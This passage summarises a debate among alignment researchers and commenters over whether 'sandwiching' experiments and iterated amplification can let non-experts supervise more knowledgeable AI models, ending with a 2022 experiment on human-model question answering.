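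Wentworth considered sandwiching the most promising part of Cotra's proposal. But he gave an 80 per cent chance that solving the problem in a way that carries over between fields would take major conceptual progress. His reason was that people have faced the same problem for centuries without finding a general solution, even though there is plenty of money to be made by solving it. A business owner who needs a contract knows roughly what it should achieve but not the law, while the lawyer knows the law but not the business. Wentworth expected an owner who was also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen similar failures between product designers and engineers, and between mortgage salesmen and their customers.

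A commenter replied that the lawyer and engineer cases both involve a communication bottleneck between two human brains. A model might not have the same limit. An owner who pays a lawyer by the hour asks a few questions, but could ask a model hundreds and have separate copies of it check the answers.

Shah suggested that an owner with a year to study the relevant law might do as well as the expert. That is impractical in real life, but iterated amplification might provide the same benefit with far fewer resources. Wentworth saw no reason to expect a tree of people who each think briefly to match one person who thinks for a year. Cotra gave the example of choosing a house among hundreds of cities. She could send one copy of herself to examine each feature of each neighbourhood, have other copies combine the reports, and choose between the neighbourhoods by a knockout contest. Wentworth replied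 that this assumes problems can be split. Cotra agreed that it does, at least for judging how good an AI's proposed action is, and Christiano said that nobody knew whether it would work.

House-hunting is unusually easy to split, because the features are known in advance and one copy can check the schools without knowing the rents. Someone learning law doesn't start with a list of features, and part of what they learn is which questions to ask.

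Another commenter thought Wentworth had misdescribed sandwiching by treating it as an experiment in decomposition. Its only fixed rule is that researchers hold back the right answers for scoring, so participants may split the question or use any other method. A good result would show that non-experts can supervise a more knowledgeable model, but it would support factored cognition only if the participants had succeeded by splitting the work. The test also needs experts who agree, and another commenter doubted that it could work for moral questions, on which experts and laypeople may differ without either being mistaken.

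Sam Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version in 2022, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than similar people without help, and better than the model alone. This is encouraging for human supervision of models, but the participants worked on whole questions and did not have to split them into isolated pieces. The result also fits Wentworth's analogy, since an owner and a lawyer together can write a better contract than either alone and still do worse than an owner who knows the law.
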